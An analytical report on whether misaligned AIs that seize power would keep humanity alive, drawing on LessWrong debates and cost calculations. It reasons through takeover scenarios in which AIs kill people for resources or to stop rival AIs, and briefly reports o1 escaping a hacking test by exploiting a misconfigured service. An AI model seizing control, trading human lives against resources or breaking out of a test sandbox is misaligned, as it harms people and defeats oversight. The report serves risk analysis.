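# Would misaligned AIs care slightly about their creators, and would that save them?

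## What is in dispute, and what has to be estimated

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its developers intended. This report is about misaligned AIs capable enough to act on those goals against human wishes. Many researchers fear that such AIs could take over, meaning that they would gain effectively all power over a civilization's future. Most writing on this danger is about how likely a takeover is and how to prevent one. A smaller literature, much of it posts and comment threads on the web forum LessWrong, is about whether the AIs would keep their creators alive after a takeover. "Creators" here means the species that built the AIs, which in our case is humanity.

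Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the president and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a takeover by misaligned AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, put the chance of billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%. He thinks an AI could easily come to care about people a little, and that keeping them alive would take almost none of its resources. Both sides think a takeover would be a disaster.

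Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains why Soares and Yudkowsky expect misaligned AI. Developers train a modern AI with an optimization algorithm, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the numbers. Evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, yet people crave ice cream; training an AI to be helpful could likewise leave it with goals that nobody chose. Kraus doubts that Soares and Yudkowsky have settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or how the world will change beforehand. Those doubts all concern the run-up to a takeover. The dispute over the creators' survival assumes that a takeover has happened, so its probabilities are conditional on one, and a reader who thinks takeover unlikely can still take either side.

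### The argument from indifference

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considered an AI that gives no weight to humans or any other sentient life. The argument's only other premise is that more matter and energy would help the AI achieve whatever it wants.

An AI could burn living things for energy. Soares recalled, from a calculation he had not checked in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy one could collect from a day of sunlight on the same area. Extra energy early on would let the AI think, design and launch probes sooner. An earlier start would let it reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant ones out of reach.

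One objection is that the biosphere holds a trivial amount of energy compared with the rest of the universe, so an AI might as well mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone. Soares replied that an indifferent AI can take both, so it only has to consider whether the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it uses up. Enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures the star's output, would also freeze the Earth without the AI having to touch anyone's body.

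Soares also gave a reason an AI might kill humans that does not depend on energy. A species that has just built one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, and the second might be a real rival to the first. Soares thought killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them, because clever people would try to defeat the surveillance. One commenter answered that several AI guards for every human would use few resources compared with the energy that humans need to live. That is a fair point, but a fully indifferent AI would have no motive to spend even those few resources on guards.

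People do keep cows. Soares attributed this partly to a lack of skill, since nobody can yet take a cow apart and reassemble it into something more useful. Horses are a more telling case, because their numbers fell dramatically after the automobile arrived, and many of those left are kept because some people like having them around. On this view, trade would protect humans no better, because a capable enough AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

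The horse example also shows where the argument stops applying. Soares granted that an AI would not kill humans if it liked having them around more than anything it could make from their atoms, and said repeatedly in the comments that the post covered only an AI that does not care at all. Soares addressed slight care only briefly, giving the opinion that making an AI care even a tiny bit, once it is very capable and has reflected on its values, is almost as hard as solving alignment outright.

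Yudkowsky limited an argument in a similar way a year later in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was arguing against the claim that AIs would ignore the Earth because the Solar System is so large. An AI would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output by letting the Earth keep its sunlight, and Yudkowsky compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but would pay only if he wanted to. Yudkowsky wrote that the analogy refutes the argument from size and is not meant to show that an AI could never want to spare anyone.

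Christiano and others on the more hopeful side largely accept the conditional claim. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), agrees that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, all humans would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. They dispute whether those conditions would hold. Christiano, replying under Soares's post, called death through pure indifference possible but less likely than three other routes: AIs at war with one another might seize whatever they needed, weaker AIs might kill many people to win power, and an AI might have positive preferences that conflict with human survival. Christiano's main complaint was that Soares had not addressed the central issue. If sparing humanity takes as few resources as Christiano believes, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would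 outweigh the resources gained by killing everyone.

### Residual care and pseudokindness

The dispute is about what this report calls "residual care", a small concern for its creators that an AI holds as an end in itself, even though its main goals lie elsewhere. Christiano described it most fully in a comment under a second post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). The concern is for weak agents, meaning beings that exist, have preferences and cannot bargain with the AI or threaten it. Christiano compared it to how people treat cows. Someone who only enjoyed the look of cows could satisfy that taste better with improved cow-shaped objects, but people also care a little that the actual cows get what the cows want.

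The definition excludes spite and any other strong preference about humans that conflicts with their survival. Christiano thought it quite plausible that an AI would have such preferences. He disputed only the claim that it would care too little about humans, either way, to do anything but use them for their atoms. The definition also excludes trade, because an AI that spares humans because someone will pay for them is responding to power, even if the payer is a distant civilization.

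Residual care is also much less than general benevolence, which was the subject of Soares's second post. Soares was answering people who expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to adopt broad, inclusive values, under which all sorts of minds flourish in their own ways. Soares shares those values but thinks they are human ones that other minds would not automatically share. Christiano did not object to that. An AI could lack those values entirely and still make a trivial effort on behalf of the species that built it.

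Christiano first called this trait "kindness", though he was uneasy about the word. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued against it for a while before acknowledging that the word's ordinary meaning had probably misled him. Soares proposed "pseudokindness" instead, meaning that an agent spends some fraction of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents. A micro-pseudokind agent spends a millionth, and a pico-pseudokind agent a trillionth. Christiano estimated a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, so a millionth would be $100 million a year.

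An AI can care about its creators and still devote no resources to them. It might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still trade humanity for one extra galaxy. Such an AI has some residual care, but devotes nothing to sparing humanity whenever that would mean losing a galaxy. Christiano asked both how much of its resources an agent would devote to weak agents and how heavily that concern counts against its other preferences. Pseudokindness measures the resources devoted, while the weight of care measures how much the creators' survival or welfare counts relative to everything else the AI wants.

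### How the debate has run

Soares's two posts and the threads beneath them, all from 2023, contain most of the basic arguments. Christiano argued that we shouldn't be confident that misaligned AIs would care nothing about humans. Soares answered that there are many ways to care about a weak agent's preferences, and that few of them would give humans a future they would want. During the exchange, he shifted somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and warp them rather than kill them.

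Yudkowsky's sunlight essay revived the subject in September 2024. On 24 September, a LessWrong user who felt the earlier exchange was unresolved reposted its main comments and asked for the best arguments on each side. The replies discussed topics the first round had barely covered, such as competition among AIs and the fact that language models learn from human writing.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement includes *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which begins with the answer "Not in the way that matters." Greenblatt published his notes while people were arguing over the book, and in them he calls it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

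The disagreement continued in February 2026, when Steven Byrnes defended the premise of indifference itself in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Byrnes accepts that today's language models are not ruthless, and says this is because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people. He argues that a superintelligence would have to get its abilities by searching for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants, and he expects such a system to be callous about who lives or dies unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

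Christiano, by then a member of OpenAI's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano as seeing a high risk of takeover within three years and as thinking it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition or soon after. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate of about 10% for the coming year alone. In 2023, Christiano had also described billions of deaths as "reasonably likely", so Christiano is alarmed about takeover but still not certain that it would kill many people.

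### Survival, terms and share

People in this debate often misunderstand each other because "would we be all right?" combines three questions: whether the creators survive, under what conditions they live, and what share of the universe is used according to their values.

Estimates of survival depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt counts as dead anyone whom an AI changes into an extremely different person without informed consent. Under this definition, an upload (a person's mind run as software from a brain scan) counts as survival if the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, and otherwise as death. Soares noted that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, and would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and a stored copy of their brain ran later. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events and report different death rates. The fraction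 of people who die also differs from the chance that nobody is left. Greenblatt guesses about 50% for the first and about 25% for the second.

Survivors' lives could range from comfortable to worse than death. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a mild case, in which AIs endorse human welfare slightly and people live as well as fairly limited resources allow, but never regain control of the wider future. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them, as people might edit nature to remove parasites. An estimate of survival alone would treat both outcomes the same unless it counts the worst alterations as death, as Greenblatt's does.

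The third quantity is the share of reachable resources that goes to what the creators value. Reachable resources are all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from one planet could ever get to and use. Residual care barely increases this share. An AI that devotes a billionth of everything to humanity may give every living person a good life, but the creators' values still lose the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares call a loss on that scale a tragedy in its own right, whether or not some happy humans survive in a terrarium. The share also doesn't depend only on human survival. In the second post, Soares would consider it a win if the future were full of strange artificial or alien minds enjoying themselves in ways humans can hardly follow, which could in principle happen with no humans left.

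How alarming a forecast sounds depends on which quantity the writer has in mind. In the first thread, Soares admitted he had not thought much about whether humanity might end up with a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because he thought this mattered little compared with losing the cosmos. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families get killed, so a warning of near-certain death misleads them if death is not near-certain. The objection seems right for public warnings. Soares disputed both its claim about what people would value on reflection and its suggestion that survival with a small share is likely.

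### The questions an estimate must answer

Estimating whether an AI's creators would survive requires first estimating what fraction of reachable resources the AI would give up by keeping them alive, and how much it would have to care about them to do so. If the fraction is small, the next question is whether an AI would come to care that much. The oldest evidence comes from humans, the only species known to show some care of this kind, and the behaviour of present-day language models provides newer evidence.

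If an AI cares about its creators when it takes over, that care then has to last. The AI may revise its values as it learns more, and it may face competitors that aren't held back by caring about their creators. If the care does last, would the AI care for its creators in a way they would want, or would it change them into something else? And if it doesn't care about them, could it still spare them for another reason, such as the prospect of payment from other civilizations?

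Estimating the chance of survival, and its terms, requires combining these answers with the chance that people die in the struggle for power, whatever the winner's preferences. The share of the cosmos needs a separate calculation, because other civilizations may also build such machines. If misaligned AIs take over from many species, we have to estimate how much of the universe would still carry the values of species like ours.

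## What sparing the creators would cost, and when a small preference would pay for it

### The price in sunlight

The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches very little of the light. Let R be the Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres, and d its distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. By the time sunlight has travelled that far, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², so the fraction it intercepts is

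πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, took this fraction as the price of leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere so that the Earth could keep its daylight. The $77 in his comparison is the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion.

The AI might have to do more than leave a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach the Earth. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay noted that the collectors would radiate their absorbed energy as heat, so the Earth would get its usual sunlight and about as much again in infrared. The AI would then need a shield, or some way to send the heat elsewhere. The commenter didn't think this would take much more of the AI's resources.

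Keeping people alive would take far less energy than keeping the Earth's daylight. Yudkowsky noted that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, but even if people needed a thousand times as much energy as their bodies use, that would be less than 1% of the Earth's sunlight.

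The fractions so far are of one star's output, but the cost of sparing, c, is a fraction of everything the AI could ever reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimated that a civilization starting from the Earth today could reach at most about 20 billion galaxies, which together give off about 10²⁰ times as much light as the Sun. The Earth's daylight is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that, and an AI that let its creators have their whole star would give up one part in 10²⁰. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the same correction but doubted that anyone's view depended on it.

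### The price of delay

An AI that spared people would lose much more from delay than from giving up sunlight. If it built factories and power plants as fast as it could, the heat and pollution would make the Earth unlivable. Christiano, commenting under *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought this was a much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. To keep people alive, the AI would have to slow down for a while or move them somewhere safe. Christiano guessed that this would set it back by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, guessed less than a month and thought the delay would very likely be less than a year. Neither derived the figure, and Christiano said the delay depends a lot on how the AI's growth unfolds.

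What a delay costs is easier to work out, because it follows from the expansion of the universe. Light that leaves the Earth today can get no farther than

D = ∫ dt ÷ a(t), taken from now to the infinite future,

with time in years and distance in light years. Here a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. Space will eventually grow exponentially, so the integral is finite, and some galaxies are too far away for anything from here to reach. Ord puts D at 16.5 billion light years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) has 16.6 billion.

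Each year of waiting removes one year from the start of the integral, which shortens D by one light year because a(t) is 1 today. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by three times the fraction that the radius does, or 3 ÷ 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year. A civilization that travels at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter, but it loses about the same fraction of it with each year of delay.

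The table applies Ord's rate to shorter and longer delays. For scale, it also shows the same fraction of humanity's yearly income of about $100 trillion.

| Delay | Fraction of reachable resources lost | Same fraction of humanity's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 in 44 trillion | $2 |
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | $55 |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | $1,700 |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | $20,000 |
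| Three years | 1 in 1.7 billion | $60,000 |

Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days and a billionth to five years, so a month is well within that range. Christiano finds the view common at Soares and Yudkowsky's institute implausible, but he remarked that on that view the delay would be hours or days. An AI that outgrows the Earth within days doesn't need to delay its expansion for long, so on the pessimists' own picture of a takeover, it would give up especially little by sparing humanity.

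These figures assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as in the standard model. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model and that a different one would need a new calculation. If the expansion stopped accelerating, starting late would probably mean losing less, because distant galaxies would not keep moving out of reach in the same way.

The other gains from killing everyone are small compared with a month's delay. If Soares's figure is right, burning the whole biosphere would release less energy than the Sun puts out in a thousandth of a second, and Christiano called the resulting speed-up a rounding error. He thought the resources needed to guard against human resistance were also negligible, at least for very powerful AIs. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a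 billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

In absolute terms the losses are enormous. A year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach for good, which Ord translates into thousands of stars every second. It matters a great deal whether an AI would think of a month's delay as one part in 60 billion of what it could reach or as a quarter of a galaxy.

### Earth, shelters or uploads

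Of the ways an AI could spare its creators, leaving the Earth intact would require the largest sacrifice, because the AI would have to do more of its early building in space. Greenblatt still estimates that the AI would lose probably less than a billionth of all resources. In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt guessed a delay of under three years, and probably under one, which fits that estimate. One commenter suspected that it would matter a lot whether the AI began its Dyson sphere with material from the Earth or had to start with the Moon and then Mercury, but nobody in the exchange calculated the difference.

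Shelters would require less sacrifice from the AI. Greenblatt described how an AI might build at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, pause as needed while it moves people into them, then resume building. The oceans could boil afterwards without killing anyone inside. The pause would be most of the sacrifice. Feeding people and keeping them warm for millions of years would take almost nothing by comparison, since even a whole star is a very small part of the total resources available.

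Uploads would take the fewest resources, around a trillionth of the total or perhaps less by Greenblatt's estimate, but Greenblatt thought the saving over shelters might be small. Scanning eight billion people before they die also takes time, so shelters might use anywhere from the same amount of resources to a thousand times as much. An AI would scan everyone's brain and discard the bodies purely to save resources only if it cared enough to scan people but too little to shelter them. That range is narrow compared with how widely the strength of an AI's concern might vary.

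### Impatience and races

These estimates all assume a patient AI with no competitors. If an AI instead valued everything 3% less for each year it had to wait, roughly as a person might, it would lose a quarter of a percent of everything it wants by waiting a month. That is about 150 million times what a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt warns that a very small motivation may not be enough if a month's delay loses the AI much more than a millionth of what it wants. The loss reaches about a millionth at a discount rate of only about a thousandth of a percent a year.

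Such an AI would hardly care about distant galaxies either. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a resource it gets in a thousand years is worth less than a trillionth of the same resource today. The resources that matter to it are nearby, and the Earth is a significant part of those.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay claimed never to have seen code without a strong time discount. Developers commonly use one when they train a system by trial and error, so that it gives more weight to rewards that come soon. The trained system wouldn't necessarily discount its own goals at the same rate. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely. If the delay before a takeover is complete removes much of its value to an AI, the AI has less reason to attempt one and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

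Even patient AIs can lose a lot by sparing people if they are racing each other. Christiano explained that going a couple of days faster hardly increases the total resources AIs end up with, but it can give one of them a much larger share. Suppose two equally strong AIs double their industry every month, and one of them pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival is now twice its size. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their strength, the AI that paused gets a third rather than a half. If both had paused, each would have lost one part in 60 billion. Even if one AI paused alone for just two days, it would lose about 2% of its share.

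Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner soon faces no rivals and again loses almost nothing by delaying. AIs that coordinate well could also keep that loss small by agreeing to wait. One commenter in the same thread observed that they could just as easily divide up the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity. An agreement would reduce what the AIs lose by sparing people, but at least some of them would still have to want to spare them. Competition might also change what the AIs care about, which is a separate problem.

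If killing most people during the takeover would increase an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up 1% of everything it expects to gain, about 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. Greenblatt therefore doubts that a very small motivation would prevent many deaths then, though a large one could.

### From a small weight to a share

For an AI that has already won and is in no hurry, c is probably between a billionth and a trillionth. Whether a slight preference for sparing its creators would lead the AI to give up that much depends on how it weighs one good against another. Let its total resources be 1, and let w be the weight it gives to care for its creators, relative to a weight of 1 for everything else it wants.

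Suppose the AI treats its creators' survival as a yes-or-no good, so that giving them more than they need to survive adds nothing. If the AI spares them, it gains w and loses c, so it spares them whenever w is greater than c. With a month's delay, c is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. A weight of one billionth is about sixty times larger than that, while a weight of one trillionth is too small. Once w is greater than c, increasing it further gets the creators nothing beyond survival.

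A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave an example of this kind of AI. It loses 1 unit for each human killed, gains 10 units for giving humans a star to use as they like, and gains 1,000 units for using the star itself. It would never give humans a star just to benefit them, but it would lose 8 billion units by killing eight billion people, as much as it would gain from using 8 million stars. The commenter concluded that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, but on Ord's figures it would let them die rather than wait an afternoon. Thousands of stars become unreachable every second, so it would lose 8 million of them within about half an hour. It would still give up the Solar System to keep its creators alive.

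Now suppose that both goods have diminishing returns, so that each doubling of resources is worth the same as the last. If x is the share that goes to the creators, the AI maximizes

ln(1 − x) + w ln x.

At the best choice of x, giving the creators slightly more adds as much value as it takes from everything else, so w ÷ x = 1 ÷ (1 − x). This gives x = w ÷ (1 + w), which is almost exactly w when w is small. A weight of one billionth gives the creators a billionth of everything, or about 20 galaxies, which is far more than bare survival in a shelter. But the model favors the creators by using a logarithm, which is minus infinity at zero, so any concern at all rules out leaving them with nothing.

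In the third case, both goods are linear, so each extra galaxy is worth the same as the last. The AI maximizes (1 − x) + wx. Moving one unit of resources to the creators gains w and loses 1, so when w is below 1 the best x is zero. An AI that cares 99% as much about its creators as about its main goals still gives them nothing.

| Weight of care | Survival is a yes-or-no good, at the cost of a month | Both goods are logarithmic | Both goods are linear |
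|---|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | Creators die | A fiftieth of a galaxy | Nothing |
| One billionth | Creators survive | 20 galaxies | Nothing |
| One half | Creators survive | A third of everything | Nothing |

A commenter's criticism of Greenblatt's notes rests on the linear case. The commenter called it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about something would devote a small percentage of its resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, if preserving the Earth means giving up a galaxy, an AI compares the Earth with that galaxy, however many billions of others there are. On this view, small motivations are not enough by default, and the AI would need some extra feature, such as a taste for variety or strongly diminishing returns on everything else it wants.

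The criticism is right about the linear case, but its condition is stricter than necessary, because the AI's other goals can be linear. If only the creators' welfare has diminishing returns, the AI maximizes (1 − x) + w ln x, and the best share for them is again w. The AI's main goals can also be linear in the yes-or-no case. The creators' first resources must be worth much more than their later ones, and the AI's concern for the creators must be large enough relative to everything it could reach.

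Greenblatt replied that a small motivation meant one strong enough for the AI to actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, and thought this was a natural kind of caring. Greenblatt said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agreed that some people care in this way, but didn't think it described a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning well. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

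If an AI discovered that the universe held twice as many galaxies as it had thought, it might give up twice as much for its creators if its mind were made of parts that bargain with one another. In a standard model of bargaining, a part with a billionth of the influence gets about a billionth of the resources, however large the total, as in the logarithmic case. An agent that adds up everything it wants on one fixed scale would not give more, and in a larger universe it would lose more galaxies with each month of delay. Human behavior is weak evidence here because no one has ever faced a choice on this scale. Yudkowsky similarly points out that people who seem to have no wish to rule the universe have never had the chance.

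### Would an AI use everything it could reach?

The yes-or-no model assumes that more resources would always help the AI achieve its main goals. If they wouldn't, the AI might be able to spare its creators without giving up anything it cared about. Yudkowsky argues that at least some of its goals would be open-ended. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, there is probably at least one that it could always satisfy slightly better with more energy, and that is enough to make it want all the sunlight. He also doesn't think developers would settle for an easygoing AI. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developers would consider it a failure and build another AI.

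Yudkowsky's example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a test of hacking ability, the computer o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control service, and used it to launch a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky thinks this persistence is part of what models learn from training on hard problems. He compares it to the way Stockfish, a chess program, contests every pawn.

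Commenters gave counterexamples from other games. One described matches in which AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was ahead by 1.5 or 2.5 points near the end and then played carelessly until it won by half a point. Its training rewarded winning regardless of the margin, so once it was sure to win, it gained nothing from extra points. Go programs that are rewarded for the margin reportedly play much more ruthlessly.

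So a highly capable system doesn't have to grab everything. But AlphaGo didn't give up points to help its opponents, and an AI that didn't care about the last billionth of its resources might waste them on anything. It would also need to be able to satisfy all of its goals without those resources. An AI with both limited and open-ended goals could still do its creators some good. It would first satisfy the limited goals that needed few resources, whenever each was worth more to it than the resources it needed, and use the rest for the open-ended goals. Keeping its creators alive could be one of those limited goals.

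### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky added that even if Arnault gave his wealth away at random, $77 at a time, he would probably never fund any particular use of the money. He would run out before making three billion gifts, and there are far more than three billion ways to use $77.

On Ord's figures, the comparison to asking Arnault for $77 overstates what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. For a patient AI without rivals, a month's delay is like asking him for about $3, and a year's delay for $34. But these smaller amounts don't affect Yudkowsky's argument, which would be just as good if the request were for a penny.

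A rich agent can give away a fair amount and still give nothing to any particular applicant. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay put Arnault's charitable giving at around $100 million, or roughly 0.1% of his wealth. That would pay for more than a million gifts of $77, yet a stranger who wrote to him asking for $77 would probably get nothing. According to another commenter, an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates as the example and addressed this point directly, saying that Gates gives to causes he has chosen, which do not include you.

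How much this should worry the creators depends on whether they are like a random applicant. One commenter thought they were not, because billions of people could ask Arnault for $77, while an AI has only one species of creators to save. The commenter added that Arnault might well pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Another commenter replied in the voice of a future AI that also had many generations of earlier AIs to consider, each with as good a claim as humanity's. This reply noted that humans had driven many species extinct and had set aside very little land for their own primate relatives. The best answer to it, also from the thread, is that humans already exist. An AI can overlook most possible causes, but it has to decide what happens to the people living on the planet where it starts. It is therefore more likely to have some preference about them, though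 that preference may not be kind.

The essay also considers whether the creators could trade for their own sunlight. A country can gain from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more efficient country needs 26 hours of work and the less efficient one needs 50. If each does more of what it is relatively good at and they exchange the surplus, they need 25 and 45 hours. The calculation assumes that both countries will continue to exist and keep their land. It doesn't show that the less efficient country produces more with its land than the more efficient one could. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. If an AI could get more from the Earth's sunlight than humans could offer in return, trade with humans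 would give it no reason to leave them the sunlight. Outside parties, however, might have much more to offer as payment.

### Preferences that pull the other way

A kind preference can be large enough to justify the sacrifice that sparing the creators requires and still be outweighed by another preference. Many people sincerely prefer that animals not suffer, and giving up meat would cost most of them little money, but they eat it anyway because they like it more than they mind the suffering. If v is what the AI would gain by doing something else with its creators, it spares them only when w is greater than c + v. Since c is so small, the outcome usually depends on whether w is larger than v. A weight of one billionth is many times what is needed to justify a month's delay, but an opposed preference of one hundred-millionth would outweigh it.

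Christiano suggested that an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might simply dislike humans. The commenter who raised the peaches and apples added that an AI might want to make the Earth beautiful, save its ecosystem, grow its economy or fill it with intelligent life, and do so in a way that killed everyone. If small motivations matter at all, the commenter argued, these matter too, and there is no reason to expect the AI to act on kindness towards humans rather than on one of them.

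Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive takes few resources, even while doing something that destroys the Earth. This is a good answer to preferences about the planet, because an AI that wants a data centre where the Earth is can move people into shelters first, and v is then no more than the resources needed to move them. It doesn't help against preferences about the creators themselves, because an AI can't satisfy those somewhere else. The meat-eater's preference is like this, at least until meat grown without animals is as good and as cheap.

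### Priorities nobody gets round to

An AI might also have the preference and enough resources to satisfy it, but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their other work. There are many small problems that most people would each pay a dollar to fix, if fixing them took no time or attention. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that AIs would fail this way, and suggests that AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed than people to attend to small priorities.

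One commenter on LessWrong went further, arguing that just working out how much sunlight to spare would probably use more resources than the sunlight was worth. That seems wrong for any AI whose concern for its creators is at least a billionth as large as its other goals. A billionth of everything it can reach is 20 galaxies, far more than it could use up deliberating about the Earth. Timing is a more serious problem, because the AI has to protect its creators during the first weeks or months of its expansion, when it has many urgent things to do and few resources. If it waits until resources are plentiful, its creators may already be dead.

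Christiano's main reason for thinking that an AI would act on such a small concern is that a trillionth is so little. For all of humanity, it would be $100 a year. He pointed out that most human societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

The comparison does show how weak a preference would be enough. But when humanity spends $100 on an obscure cause, it is because a few people care a great deal and take the trouble to pay, not because eight billion people each care very slightly. A single AI would have no such enthusiasts, unless some part of its mind played the same role.

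## Whether care would arise: the argument from the human example

In a 2023 comment under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argued that AIs might care slightly about weak agents. His main reason was that people do. Humans are the only advanced minds we have seen, and he believes they would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. Human preferences are also many and messy, and they vary between people and within each person. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Selection has almost no effect on a concern that small, so whether a mind has it depends on quirks of how such minds form, which nobody can predict well.

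Christiano had the impression that Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% sure an AI's kindness would fall below one part in a trillion. He saw no grounds for such confidence that an AI would be a million times less kind than humans, the only example we have. He also wrote that he had no idea under what conditions evolved minds would be kind.

A simple model shows how much the messiness of preferences helps. Suppose an AI's preferences have N equally weighted parts, and each part independently has a probability p of being kind. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

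1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᵖᴺ.

With a thousand parts and a p of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one part is kind is 63%. That part would then have a thousandth of the total weight, far more than the creators need. If p is one in a million, the chance falls to 0.1%. If the parts all resemble one another, the chance is just p, however many parts there are. So messiness helps only if the parts vary independently and kindness isn't extremely rare among them.

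Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would share the human readiness to care about anything one comes across. Their book describes aliens who care how many stones are in their nests, and they expect at least one reader to carry 41 stones into the house just to prove how varied human values are. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement they call this readiness an "idiosyncratic human quirk", perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal life. But Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight also relies on an AI with many wants, since he supposes that one want in a hundred would be open-ended. He can consistently accept that argument and reject Christiano's only if kind wants are much rarer than open-ended ones.

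### What people spend on weaker creatures

We can check the premise about humans against what they spend. A millionth of humanity's yearly income is $100 million. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and two partners, estimated that conservation spending in 2019 was $124 billion to $143 billion, more than a thousand times as much. It also estimated that governments spent two to four times the conservation total on subsidies that damage nature. Charities that work for farmed animals have far less money, perhaps $250 million a year worldwide.

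| Spending | Dollars a year | Millionths of humanity's income |
|---|---|---|
| Charities for farmed animals | About 250 million | 2.5 |
| Conservation | 124–143 billion | 1,200–1,400 |
| Subsidies that damage nature | 274–542 billion | 2,700–5,400 |
| Meat | Roughly 1 trillion | 10,000 |

Much conservation spending protects clean water, fisheries and scenery that people want for themselves, and the rest goes more to preserving species and habitats than to giving individual animals what they want. The charities fit Christiano's definition better. Their budgets only slightly exceed a millionth, but they leave out the cost of laws such as the European Union's 2012 ban on bare cages for hens, which makes eggs more expensive. On balance Christiano's figure looks right, and people certainly spend at least a trillionth, or $100 a year.

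People also do enormous harm to the same creatures. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered for food each year, so the charities have about a third of a cent for each one. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that people had driven at least 680 vertebrate species extinct since the sixteenth century and that about a million species were threatened with extinction. One LessWrong commenter concluded that humanity devotes much more to harming animals than to animal rights.

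Christiano had allowed for this. He wrote that people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them get something else, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Meat and farmland are large gains, so the slaughter figures are compatible with his premise. A better test would be a case where people could spare a species by giving up almost nothing. In 1844 hunters killed the last known breeding pair of great auks, on an island off Iceland, because a dealer wanted specimens. A small payment would have saved the birds, and surely someone in Europe would have made it. In 1987, when only 27 California condors remained, American biologists took all of them into captivity to breed, and there are now more than 500. Whether humans protected these birds depended on who was making the decision and when.

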